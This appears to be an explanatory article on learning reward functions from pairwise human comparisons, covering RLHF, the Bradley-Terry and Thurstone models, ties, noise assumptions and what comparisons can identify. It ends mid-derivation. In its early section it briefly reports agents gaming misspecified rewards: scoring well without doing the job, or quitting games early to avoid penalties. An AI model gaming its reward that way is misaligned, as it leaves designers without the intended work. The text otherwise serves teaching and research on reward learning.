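# Learning rewards from pairwise comparisons of agent behaviour: the Bradley-Terry approach and its psychological basis

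## How an agent can learn a goal from choices between two clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for giving an artificial agent a goal. People look at two samples of the agent's behaviour and say which is better, a program fits a numerical score to their answers, and the agent trains to raise that score. The approach began in robotics and is now a common part of training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The program usually fits the score with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952.

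Designers could ask people to mark each clip out of ten, but many prefer pairs because they believe people judge which of two clips is better more reliably than they judge how good one clip is. This psychological claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

### Goals that are easy to recognise and hard to write down

An agent is a program that acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. The sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory, and a short stretch of it is a segment, or clip. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function that gives each step a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the total.

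For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often yields an agent that scores well without doing the job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes cases in which agents collect intermediate rewards but never reach the goal, or quit a game early to avoid penalties.

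Tuning a reward by hand takes many revisions, even for a simple problem. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners with advanced degrees to tune the reward for Lunar Lander, a game of landing a craft between two flags. The reward's eight components were already defined, and participants chose only the weights. Five participants worked without special help. They changed their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results reached the landing pad in about 20 percent of trials. The other six saw a running score of how well their weights matched an expert's preferences. They made 44 changes on average, and their agents reached the pad in 63 percent of trials. Both groups were very small.

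An agent can instead learn from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from them, and imitation learning copies the demonstrated behaviour directly. Both need someone who can perform the task, and a person cannot easily demonstrate how a machine with many joints and a non-human body should move. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the learner struggles to outdo its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

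Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. It is unclear what formula would reward this backflip, and no human has the right body to demonstrate it. But anyone who watches a clip can tell whether the robot is getting closer.

### The training loop

In principle a person could sit beside the agent and hand out rewards by hand. Modern reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, though, so this is hopelessly expensive. Christiano and colleagues put a reward model in the person's place: a learned estimate of the reward function, in their case a neural network. People then judge only a small sample of the behaviour, under 1 percent of it in these experiments, and the reward model scores the rest. Three processes run side by side, none waiting for the others:

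1. The agent acts in its environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of segments from those trajectories and sends them to a person to compare.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and its updated version goes back to the first process.

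Each clip lasts between one and two seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps of behaviour on the robotics tasks. The person sees two clips and can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program records a choice as a full vote for that clip. It records a tie as half a vote for each, which still pulls the two scores together. If the person chooses "can't tell", the program discards the pair.

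The person judges the clip as a whole, but the reward model must assign a number to every step. The fitting procedure therefore adds up the predicted rewards within each clip and adjusts them so that the clip people tend to choose has the larger sum. A choice doesn't show which moment in the clip led to it, so the procedure has to estimate this from many overlapping examples.

The contractors who gave most of these answers followed instructions rather than their own taste. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and the instructions explained what counted as better. For the one-legged hopper, movement to the right came first and height broke ties. For a reaching arm, a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance from the target ranked above one in which it was near the target half the time and far from it the other half. Contractors who judged Atari games first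 had to play the game themselves for five minutes, and then had to judge only the events in the clip, ignoring how the agent got into its situation. "Preference" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because on these tasks people were applying a stated standard and their answers could be right or wrong by that standard.

The system also has to choose which pairs to show a person, because 1,000 segments form 499,500 possible pairs. The 2017 system trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers. It then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, predicted the human's choice with each model, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give the left clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning, at least one prediction will be badly off whichever clip the person picks. If all three give it 70 percent, the answer will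 be less informative. Christiano and colleagues call the method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

The comparisons continue throughout training but become less frequent. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of them used clips from an untrained agent. Later clips matter because the agent keeps reaching situations that the early clips didn't contain, and the reward model can be badly wrong about those.

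### From handwriting specimens to language models

The statistical part of this method is much older than the agents. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone treated this inconsistency as data. The more lopsided the split of answers, the further apart the two specimens lie on the observer's mental scale.

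Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, in a paper on the design of experiments. It closely resembles Thurstone's simplest case but uses a slightly different curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had reached an equivalent model in the 1920s while ranking chess players. *Paired Comparisons*, a later review by Bradley, lists food technology, marketing research and sports as the main fields that used such methods.

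Robotics researchers began using comparisons to train agents in 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag designed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarms of small robots in mind, because a designer can neither take the place of a single robot in a swarm nor say in advance what each one should do. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, an algorithm estimates a score from the rankings, and the robot uses the score to search for a better policy. The expert only needs to know which behaviour comes closer to the goal. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduced the number of rankings needed by choosing the comparisons more carefully, and they report that a couple of dozen were enough for a competent policy on two small test problems.

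Those experts ranked whole trajectories. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also in 2012. They asked the expert to compare two runs from the same starting state, usually ten steps long, and thought these clips would be easier to assess. They did not test this on people, because their "expert" was a program that compared each clip with a hidden target policy and made occasional random errors.

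In 2017, Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but no longer required them to begin from the same state, and they added neural networks and judgments from real people. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, using less than ten times as much human time.

The method was later applied to language models, with a person reading two responses to the same prompt and picking one. A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token could count as an action with its own reward, but usually the whole response is in effect a single step. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the standard formulation, in which each combination of prompt and response has one fixed, unknown reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model usually produces its number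 at the end of the response. This removes the problem of working out how much each moment contributed to the person's choice. The person's task is also different, because reading a text may require knowing whether it is true, while the earlier task was to watch a second or two of movement, so evidence about one task is weak evidence about the other.

Researchers still use the clip format in the field where it began. Muslimani and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most methods for learning from trajectory preferences closely follow the 2017 framework. *PrefO2O* (October 2026) uses choices between two segments and allows "indifferent" as a third answer. Training on rankings rather than ratings is also common practice in language modelling, according to the 2026 version of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some labelers can mark one response as much better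 or only a little better, but developers often reduce those grades to a win or loss before training.

The judge is no longer always a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of a simulated robot arm, uses a model that handles images and text as the judge. Facts about human psychology cannot justify asking such a model for comparisons.

### What users of the method claim

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give "consistent comparisons" much more easily than they could score single clips consistently, especially for the simulated robots and for new behaviours, such as the backflip, that had no existing reward function. In their introduction, they say only that comparisons were easier "in some domains". Both statements are based on experience. They don't report measuring how consistent people were with either kind of answer, and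 when they tested scores against comparisons, a program supplied both.

The claim has since become broader. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that comparisons are often "easier and more reliable" than assigning numerical rewards. This version replaces "consistent" with "reliable" and no longer mentions robots.

*PrefO2O* makes the related claim that relative judgments are easier to give than demonstrations, and Lambert says that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Both claims are plausible, and both are reasons to ask people for judgments instead of demonstrations. They don't favour comparisons over ratings, because someone who rates a single clip of a backflip also avoids having to demonstrate one.

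Users have other reasons for liking pairs, and these do not all stand or fall with the psychological claim:

- Comparisons need no shared scale. If one labeler hands out 2s and 3s and another 4s and 5s, somebody has to work out whether the first saw worse clips or is just stricter. The same trouble arises when one person grows stricter over an afternoon. A strict judge and a lenient one can still pick the same winner.
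- Non-experts can answer. The contractors in 2017 began with one or two sentences about each task and a short guide to good and bad behaviour.
- Answers are quick. Those contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average, so that even several thousand comparisons fitted into about five hours.

Only the point about scales is clearly an advantage of comparisons over ratings. Non-experts can also rate clips, and a rating requires watching one clip instead of two. Christiano and colleagues did not report how long ratings would have taken. Pairs are also mathematically convenient, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes their popularity to their simplicity and natural fit with statistical models of choice.

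### Three meanings of "more reliable"

Much of the confusion about the psychological claim comes from the word "reliable", which can mean at least three things about a set of judgments. Repeat consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Agreement is how closely different people's judgments of the same items match. Validity is how well the judgments reflect what the designer wants to measure.

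An invented example shows how much these can differ. The instruction is that a simulated cheetah should run to the right as fast as possible. In clip A it covers two metres in high, graceful leaps. In clip B it shuffles but covers three metres in the same time, so B is the right answer. A large group of labelers sees this pair twice, a week apart.

| How the labelers judge | Same answer a week later | Two labelers agree | Answer is right |
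|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone falls for the handsome leaps and picks A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 100% | about 50% | 50% |
| Each picks B seven times in ten, at random | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The 58 percent is the chance that two independent answers are both right (0.7 × 0.7) or both wrong (0.3 × 0.3). These careless labelers look hardly better than chance by the first two measures, but a majority vote over 25 such answers is right about 98 percent of the time because their errors are independent and tend to cancel out. Extra votes don't correct the labelers who all admire the leaps, because they share the same error.

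In reward learning, random inconsistency means the designer has to buy more answers, but a shared mistake goes into the reward model as if it were part of the goal, and the agent then trains to leap. With text, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A labeler with that habit could be perfectly consistent about it. When the question is partly one of taste, two labelers can disagree without either being mistaken, and a single reward function will misdescribe the preferences of at least one of them.

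Christiano and colleagues describe comparisons as "consistent", which most naturally means that the same contractor would give the same answer if asked again. They may also have meant that answers from different contractors fitted together. Calling comparisons consistent is not a claim that they are valid.

The three also differ in how hard they are to check. A researcher can measure repeat consistency by showing the same person the same pair again, and agreement by showing the pair to several people. Validity is harder to measure because it requires an outside standard for the right answer. The score provides one in an Atari game, but there is none for tasks like the backflip, which are the reason for asking people to compare clips.

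## How the Bradley-Terry model turns choices into rewards

The Bradley-Terry model is a formula for the probability that a person picks one item over another, given a score for each. To fit the model, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The reasoning behind the formula began as a theory of perception.

### Two fluctuating impressions

Thurstone supposed that each time a person looks at a specimen, some inner process places it at a point on a scale, such as a scale of excellence. The point varies from one look to the next. The most common point is the specimen's scale value, S, and the spread around it, σ, is larger for more ambiguous specimens. An observer who compares two specimens has one impression of each and names the specimen that made the stronger impression at that moment.

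If the impressions follow bell curves, so does the difference between them. Thurstone's law turns the split of answers into a distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the observed proportion of choices converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The equations cannot be solved in this full form because every pair adds its own unknown r. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, r is zero and all specimens have the same spread, which serves as the unit of measurement. The law then becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂. If 76 percent of judgments favour the first specimen, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the two specimens are 1.0 units apart.

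The discarded r matters for the claim that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. An observer in a generous mood sees both specimens as a little better than usual, so the two errors partly cancel in a comparison, whereas a rating of one specimen would include the mood's full effect. Raising r from zero to 0.5 increases agreement with the true order from 76 to 84 percent at the same distance of 1.0. But Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone guessed that contrast would be slight for complex material such as handwriting, and set r to zero. In this theory, comparisons can therefore be more reliable than ratings, but the size of the advantage depends on how much of the error the two impressions share.

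### From the bell curve to the logistic curve

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same story if the impressions instead have a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided with a longer tail on the high side. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a 1967 argument for this shape. If an impression results from many small stimuli, it follows a bell curve when it is their average, but in most ordinary cases it follows a Gumbel curve when it is their maximum.

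Let items A and B have scores a and b. Under the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the impression of B falls below some level x is exp(−exp(−(x − b))). For A to win, its own impression must land at some x while B's falls below it. Adding up over every possible x gives

P(A) = ∫ exp(−(x − a)) · exp(−exp(−(x − a))) · exp(−exp(−(x − b))) dx

Substituting z = exp(−x) turns this into an easy integral from zero to infinity:

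P(A) = ∫ eᵃ · exp(−z(eᵃ + eᵇ)) dz = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Dividing top and bottom by eᵃ gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))), the logistic function of the score difference. Equivalently, a − b is the log-odds of choosing A, the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing.

The choice between the two curves rarely matters in practice. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar. If we scale the curves to agree at the distance where the higher-rated option wins 73 percent of the time, then at twice that distance the logistic curve gives 88 percent and the bell curve 89 percent. The curves differ more on lopsided pairs. At five times the distance, the logistic curve predicts an upset about once in 150 comparisons and the bell curve about once in 970.

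A good fit also doesn't show that people have Gumbel-shaped impressions. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other distributions predict the same choices between pairs. The formula can also be derived without a theory of perception. One derivation, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by Good, only requires odds to multiply: if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. A designer can therefore use the model to summarise choices without believing anything about how people make them.

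### Luce's axiom and Elo ratings

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from a rule about observable choices. Luce's choice axiom implies that every option has a positive weight, and that the chance of picking it from any set is its weight divided by the total weight of the set. With two options and weights eᵃ and eᵇ, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The axiom also applies to larger sets, so adding a third option must leave the ratio between the chances of picking the first two unchanged.

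Yellott showed that, for sets of three options, the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent impressions that satisfies the axiom. A weaker condition also leads to the Gumbel. Suppose someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a cup of milk, and then a choice from several identical cups of each, with the same number for every drink. If Thurstone's account holds and the chance of choosing coffee stays the same however many cups there are, the impressions must follow a Gumbel distribution.

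Elo ratings in chess use the same formula, a comparison that Christiano and colleagues also draw. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of 10 to 1. A reward difference of 1.0 is worth about 174 Elo points, so a clip with that lead is like a player rated 1,674 facing one rated 1,500. Adding 100 points to both players' ratings would not change the odds, and neither would adding a constant to all rewards when clips are equally long. The fit therefore does not determine the overall level of reward.

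### From items to clips

A statistician who ranks chess players estimates a separate score for each player and needs a chain of games that connects them all. Separate scores would not work for training an agent, because it constantly produces behaviour that nobody has judged. Reward learning instead uses a reward model, which computes a reward from what the agent observes and does. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the language-model version, which takes a prompt and a response and can score responses that no labeler has seen.

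A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps, often called the partial return. Writing R(A) for this sum in clip A,

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

To fit the reward model, the program needs a measure of how badly its predictions match the answers. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ(A) · log P(A) + μ(B) · log P(B)]

The target μ is 1 for the behaviour the person chose and 0 for the other. With a clear choice, only one term of the loss is nonzero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. Minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the probability of the whole set of answers.

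How often people disagree about a pair helps determine the difference between the two rewards. If people choose A 73 percent of the time, the best-fitting difference is 1.0, and if they choose it 95 percent of the time, it is 2.9. If they always choose A, no finite difference is best, because a larger one always lowers the loss a little more. Christiano and colleagues limit this growth by penalizing large network weights.

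### One comparison worked through

Suppose the current reward model gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and the three steps of clip B rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards sum to 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, a difference of 1.0, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.0)) = 0.731.

The gradient measures how the loss would change if one step's reward rose slightly. For each step in A, it equals the predicted probability of A minus the target for A, and for each step in B, it has the same size and the opposite sign. Training moves each reward against its gradient.

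| Answer | Loss | Gradient on each step of A | Gradient on each step of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.313 | −0.269 | +0.269 |
| B | 1.313 | +0.731 | −0.731 |
| Tie | 0.813 | +0.231 | −0.231 |

A choice of A was fairly likely, so it causes a modest correction, while the less likely choice of B causes one almost three times as large. If the person chose A and each reward could change independently by a tenth of its gradient, the reward for every step in A would rise by 0.027 and the reward for every step in B would fall by the same amount. The difference would grow to 1.16 and the predicted probability of A to 0.762.

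The update changes the rewards of all three steps of A equally, including the weak third step. Training can separate good moments from bad only through the overlap between comparisons. Suppose a clip with a hop and a pause beats a clip with a stumble and a pause. The pause occurs in both clips, so the two changes to its reward cancel, while the hop's reward rises and the stumble's falls. Over thousands of answers, the rewards of moments that occur equally often in winning and losing clips tend to stay about the same. In a real network, the rewards do not change independently because they share the same weights, so raising the reward of one hop also raises the reward of similar hops in other clips.

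Clip length involves a trade-off. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Viewers needed a while just to understand a very short clip, whereas for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in line with the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time grew this way. In the robotics tasks, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames.

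### Allowing for careless answers

The logistic curve predicts very few mistakes when one clip is far better, about one in 3,000 comparisons for a difference of 8. But people sometimes press the wrong key or look away, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the viewer answers at random 10 percent of the time. In the worked example, the probability of choosing A becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the chance of a wrong answer never falls below 5 percent.

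This error floor limits the damage from a slip. Suppose the viewer accidentally picks the worse clip in the pair with a difference of 8. Without the floor, the loss is 8.0 and the push on each step is close to its maximum of 1. With the floor, the loss is 3.0 and the push is only 0.006. But if the reward model wrongly scores a bad clip far above a better one, the floor also shrinks the push from a labeler's correct answer, so the program barely corrects the mistake.

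The 10 percent figure seems to have been a judgment call. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the choice. They instead estimated the rate of random answers from 1,812 human preferences between three-step clips of a simple delivery-driving game. Including the floor didn't change the average loss on unseen answers, which was 0.620 with or without it, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50 percent every time.

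That result is weaker evidence against the floor than it looks. Knox and colleagues had already discarded 58 of their 143 participants for failing a comprehension survey, and another 35 because they had at least once preferred a clip in which the vehicle hit a sheep. This probably removed many of the blatant mistakes that a floor is meant to account for. A project that keeps all its labelers may have a greater need for a floor.

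### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula divides all the probability between A and B and leaves none for a tie. Christiano and colleagues record a tie as half a vote for each clip, which gives each a target of 0.5. In the worked example, this pushes the rewards in A down and those in B up, as the table shows. This method lets ties be used in training, but it does not predict when people will declare one.

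Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model allows for ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, write it as three weights: eᵃ for A, eᵇ for B, and δ · √(eᵃ · eᵇ) for a tie. Each answer's probability is its weight divided by the total. The parameter δ describes how readily people declare ties, and two clips with equal scores tie with probability δ / (2 + δ). Ties become rarer as the difference between the scores grows. Among the answers that are not ties, A wins exactly as often as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

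A 1967 model by Rao and Kupper instead gives the viewer a threshold, so that a difference too small to notice leads to a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that this breaks Luce's axiom, whereas Davidson's version keeps it. The practical difference shows up in the answers that remain. For the two clips above, with both models set so that equal clips tie a third of the time, the predictions are:

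| Model | A | Tie | B | A's share of the non-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 73.1% |
| Rao-Kupper | 57.6% | 26.9% | 15.5% | 78.8% |

Under Rao and Kupper's model, offering a tie button removes some of the close calls, so the remaining answers are less noisy. Under Davidson's model, the remaining answers are as noisy as they would be without the button. An experiment could decide between the two models by showing people the same pairs with and without the button.

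Davidson's model and the equal-targets method both count a tie as half a win for each side. If every pair of clips is compared equally often, both rank the clips in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. But the gaps between rewards can differ. If people answered as in the Davidson row, treating their ties as half-votes and fitting the plain model would give a difference of about 0.66 instead of 1.0. The sizes of rewards matter as well as their order, because the agent adds rewards up and trades them off against each other.

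Researchers have begun to use such models in training. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a Bradley-Terry model with ties to reward learning. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses Davidson's model as the classical baseline and fits it separately for each feature of the items.

### What the formula assumes about the viewer

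Each part of the formula corresponds to an assumption about the person watching the clips. Whether people behave this way is an empirical question.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each clip a single score, so a viewer who cares about speed, posture and safety must weigh them all on one scale. If people choose A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C about 90 percent of the time. No set of scores can describe people who usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In return for these restrictions, the model needs few parameters. Fang and colleagues explain that 999 free numbers determine the probabilities for every possible pair of 1,000 clips. The version for clips also assumes that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each moment, so a moment is worth the same whatever surrounds it. Knox and colleagues propose scoring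 clips by regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in them fall short of the best available ones.

The model assumes that the viewer's errors are independent, so misjudging the left clip does not make the viewer more or less likely to misjudge the right one. Yellott shows that an error affecting every clip equally, such as one caused by a generous mood, cancels out of the choice. But if errors are linked for some pairs and not for others, the same difference in reward produces different choice probabilities. The loss also treats each answer as independent, so ten answers from a viewer who remembers the first one count as ten pieces of evidence.

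**The model assumes that choice noise depends only on the score difference.** This means a blurred, chaotic pair of clips must be as easy to judge as a clear pair if the scores are equally far apart. Thurstone warned against assuming equal spreads "without experimental test". Because scores are summed over steps, playing both clips in the worked example twice in a row would double the difference to 2.0 and raise the predicted probability of choosing A from 73 to 88 percent, although the viewer would have seen nothing new.

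The model assumes that other options don't affect the choice between two clips, so the clips a viewer saw a minute ago must not change the current choice. In the standard objection to this assumption, a traveller takes the car half the time and a red bus the other half. If the company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, Luce's rule gives each option a probability of one third, but a traveller who doesn't care about colour would still take the car half the time. This particular problem cannot arise when viewers compare only two clips, but it can when labelers pick the best of several responses.

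The program pools everyone's answers as if a single person had given them. Thurstone thought this was safe for a group that is "not split in some curious way" by prejudice. If half the labelers always choose clip A and half always choose clip B, the program gives the clips equal scores and treats the disagreement as noise. Mixture models estimate several sets of scores at once, but Fang and colleagues call them notoriously difficult to analyze.

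**The model does not discount within a clip.** A stumble in the first frame counts as much as one in the last. If the viewer gave each step half the weight of the one before, the difference in the worked example would fall from 1.0 to 0.675, and the probability of choosing A would fall to 66 percent. Christiano and colleagues say it would also be reasonable to discount explicitly or to estimate the viewer's own discounting. Knox and colleagues are wary of building in the usual formula, which shrinks the weight by a constant factor at each step, because research in psychology and economics shows that people do not typically discount that way.

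## What statistical theory says comparisons can and cannot determine

Suppose a viewer always picks the clip with the higher score. If three clips have scores of 0, 1 and 5, this viewer prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. The viewer would give the same answers if the scores were 0, 4 and 5, so the answers show only the order of the clips, not how far apart their scores are, however often the questions are repeated.

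A judge whose answers vary as the Bradley-Terry model assumes reveals how far apart two clips' scores are, as well as which is higher. The lower-scoring clip wins 27 percent of the time when the scores are 0 and 1, but only about 2 percent when they are 0 and 4. This complicates the argument that comparisons are good because people answer them consistently. The method needs answers that usually favour the better clip, but it also needs some inconsistency that follows a known pattern.

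The same answers imply different rewards under different assumptions about noise. Suppose people choose A over B 73 percent of the time and C over D 95 percent of the time. Under the logistic curve, C's lead over D in reward is about 3.0 times A's lead over B. Under Thurstone's bell curve, it is 2.7 times as large. If viewers answer at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, 95 percent is the highest rate any pair can reach, so the answers put no upper limit on C's lead over D. C's lead is larger than A's under all three assumptions, but how much larger depends on the assumption.

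If a viewer chooses more consistently than the model assumes, by the same factor on every pair, the learned rewards are all larger by that factor and the best behaviour doesn't change. Noise that varies between pairs is more harmful. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish a small difference from a large one that is hard to notice.

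### A gamble with two possible prizes

Knox and colleagues give an example in which the missing magnitudes change what the agent should do. The agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0, or a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should choose the safe action. With either prize, a viewer who makes no errors always ranks the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip third. A reward model that has learned 9 when the true prize is 11 therefore fits every answer perfectly, but it trains the agent to choose the safe action when it should gamble.

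Upsets, in which the viewer prefers the worse clip, would distinguish the two prizes in principle. With rewards this large, however, a Bradley-Terry viewer prefers the safe clip to the winning one only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. No project would ask about one pair that often. In this example, the agent's problem is easier to solve when the viewer is less consistent. If all the rewards were ten times smaller relative to the viewer's noise, so that the prize was 1.1 or 0.9 and the loss was 1.0, the upset rates for the same pair would be 25 and 29 percent, and about 500 answers would separate them by two standard errors.

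The problem can also occur without chance events. Suppose an agent can leave a room in one step for a penalty of 10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if the penalty per step is 4 and worse if it is 6. With one-step clips, an error-free viewer prefers a detour step to the quick exit in both cases. Two-step clips would solve the problem here, but Knox and colleagues show how to recreate it for any fixed clip length by making the detour longer.

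One solution is to ask the viewer to choose between the safe result and an even chance of the win or the loss. The answer will then differ for prizes of 9 and 11, even if the viewer makes no errors. Another is for the viewer to judge decisions by their regret. With a prize of 11, such a viewer ranks both gambling clips above the safe one, even the clip that ends in a loss. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited, error-free regret-based comparisons are enough to determine the best behaviour. But the viewer must already be able to recognise the best decision and ignore bad luck.

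### A constant that cancels out

Noise doesn't help with the second counterexample. An agent loses 1 point on every step until it reaches a goal, so it should hurry. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes the agent gain 1 point per step instead. When two clips of equal length are compared, the added constant cancels out, as it does with Elo ratings, so the probability of each answer stays the same.

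The change reverses the agent's behaviour, though. If the goal is five steps away, going straight there used to earn −5, compared with −100 for wandering for 100 steps. After the change, going straight there earns 5 and wandering earns 100, so the agent avoids the goal. Both versions of the reward fit the comparisons equally well under the Bradley-Terry model.

The constant is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, because it adds the same amount to every total. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often fix the episode length. In their own grid worlds, where episodes ended at the goal, the usual model performed very badly until they added a workaround. People could also supply the missing information by comparing complete episodes of different lengths, or by making an absolute judgment of whether a single step is better or worse than nothing. *Variance-aware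 Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies a related idea to language models by adding judgments of single responses against two fixed thresholds, which determine both the level and the scale of the rewards.

Rewards for a language model's responses have a similar free constant for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities for that prompt unchanged. The best response to the prompt also stays the same, but a reward of 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a reward of 2 on another. More generally, *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by comparisons, either directly or through similar features.

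### What unlimited comparisons would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with several kinds of data, by asking which changes to the function would leave each kind unchanged. They assumed a finite number of situations and actions, a known discount factor below 1, and unlimited data from a viewer who behaves exactly as the model assumes.

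One such change is potential shaping, which assigns every situation a number called its potential. At each step, it adds the discounted potential of the new situation to the reward and subtracts the potential of the old one. Over a complete trajectory, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting situation. Shaping can therefore greatly change the rewards for individual steps without changing the best policy.

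| What the viewer provides | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of each complete trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps only |
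| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | The overall scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, also the relative sizes of the rewards |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every start, the overall scale and rewards for unreachable steps; possibly more |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles over complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every start, the overall scale and rewards for unreachable steps |

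The first two rows are nearly the same, so in this idealised setting a designer loses almost nothing by replacing exact scores with Bradley-Terry comparisons. Comparisons with errors in the expected pattern are also more informative than comparisons without errors. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they studied are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but error-free comparisons of outcomes are not.

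The result for Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips is consistent with the example of the agent that avoids its goal, because the theorem lets the viewer compare clips of different lengths, and even a single step with an empty clip. That last comparison shows whether the step is worth more than nothing. The usual training loop shows only clips of equal length, so it never includes this comparison.

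Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on the precise form of the noise. If real viewers' choices follow a different curve, unlimited data will still produce a definite reward function, but its magnitudes may be wrong. The theorems don't show how many comparisons a project needs. If the agent moves to an environment that allows steps that were impossible before, the old comparisons don't constrain the rewards for those steps.

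### The information in one answer

With a limited budget, it matters how much each answer reveals. The standard measure is Fisher information. For a choice between two clips, it is the square of the rate at which the probability *p* changes with the score difference, divided by the variance of the answer. On the logistic curve, the rate of change and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so

information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

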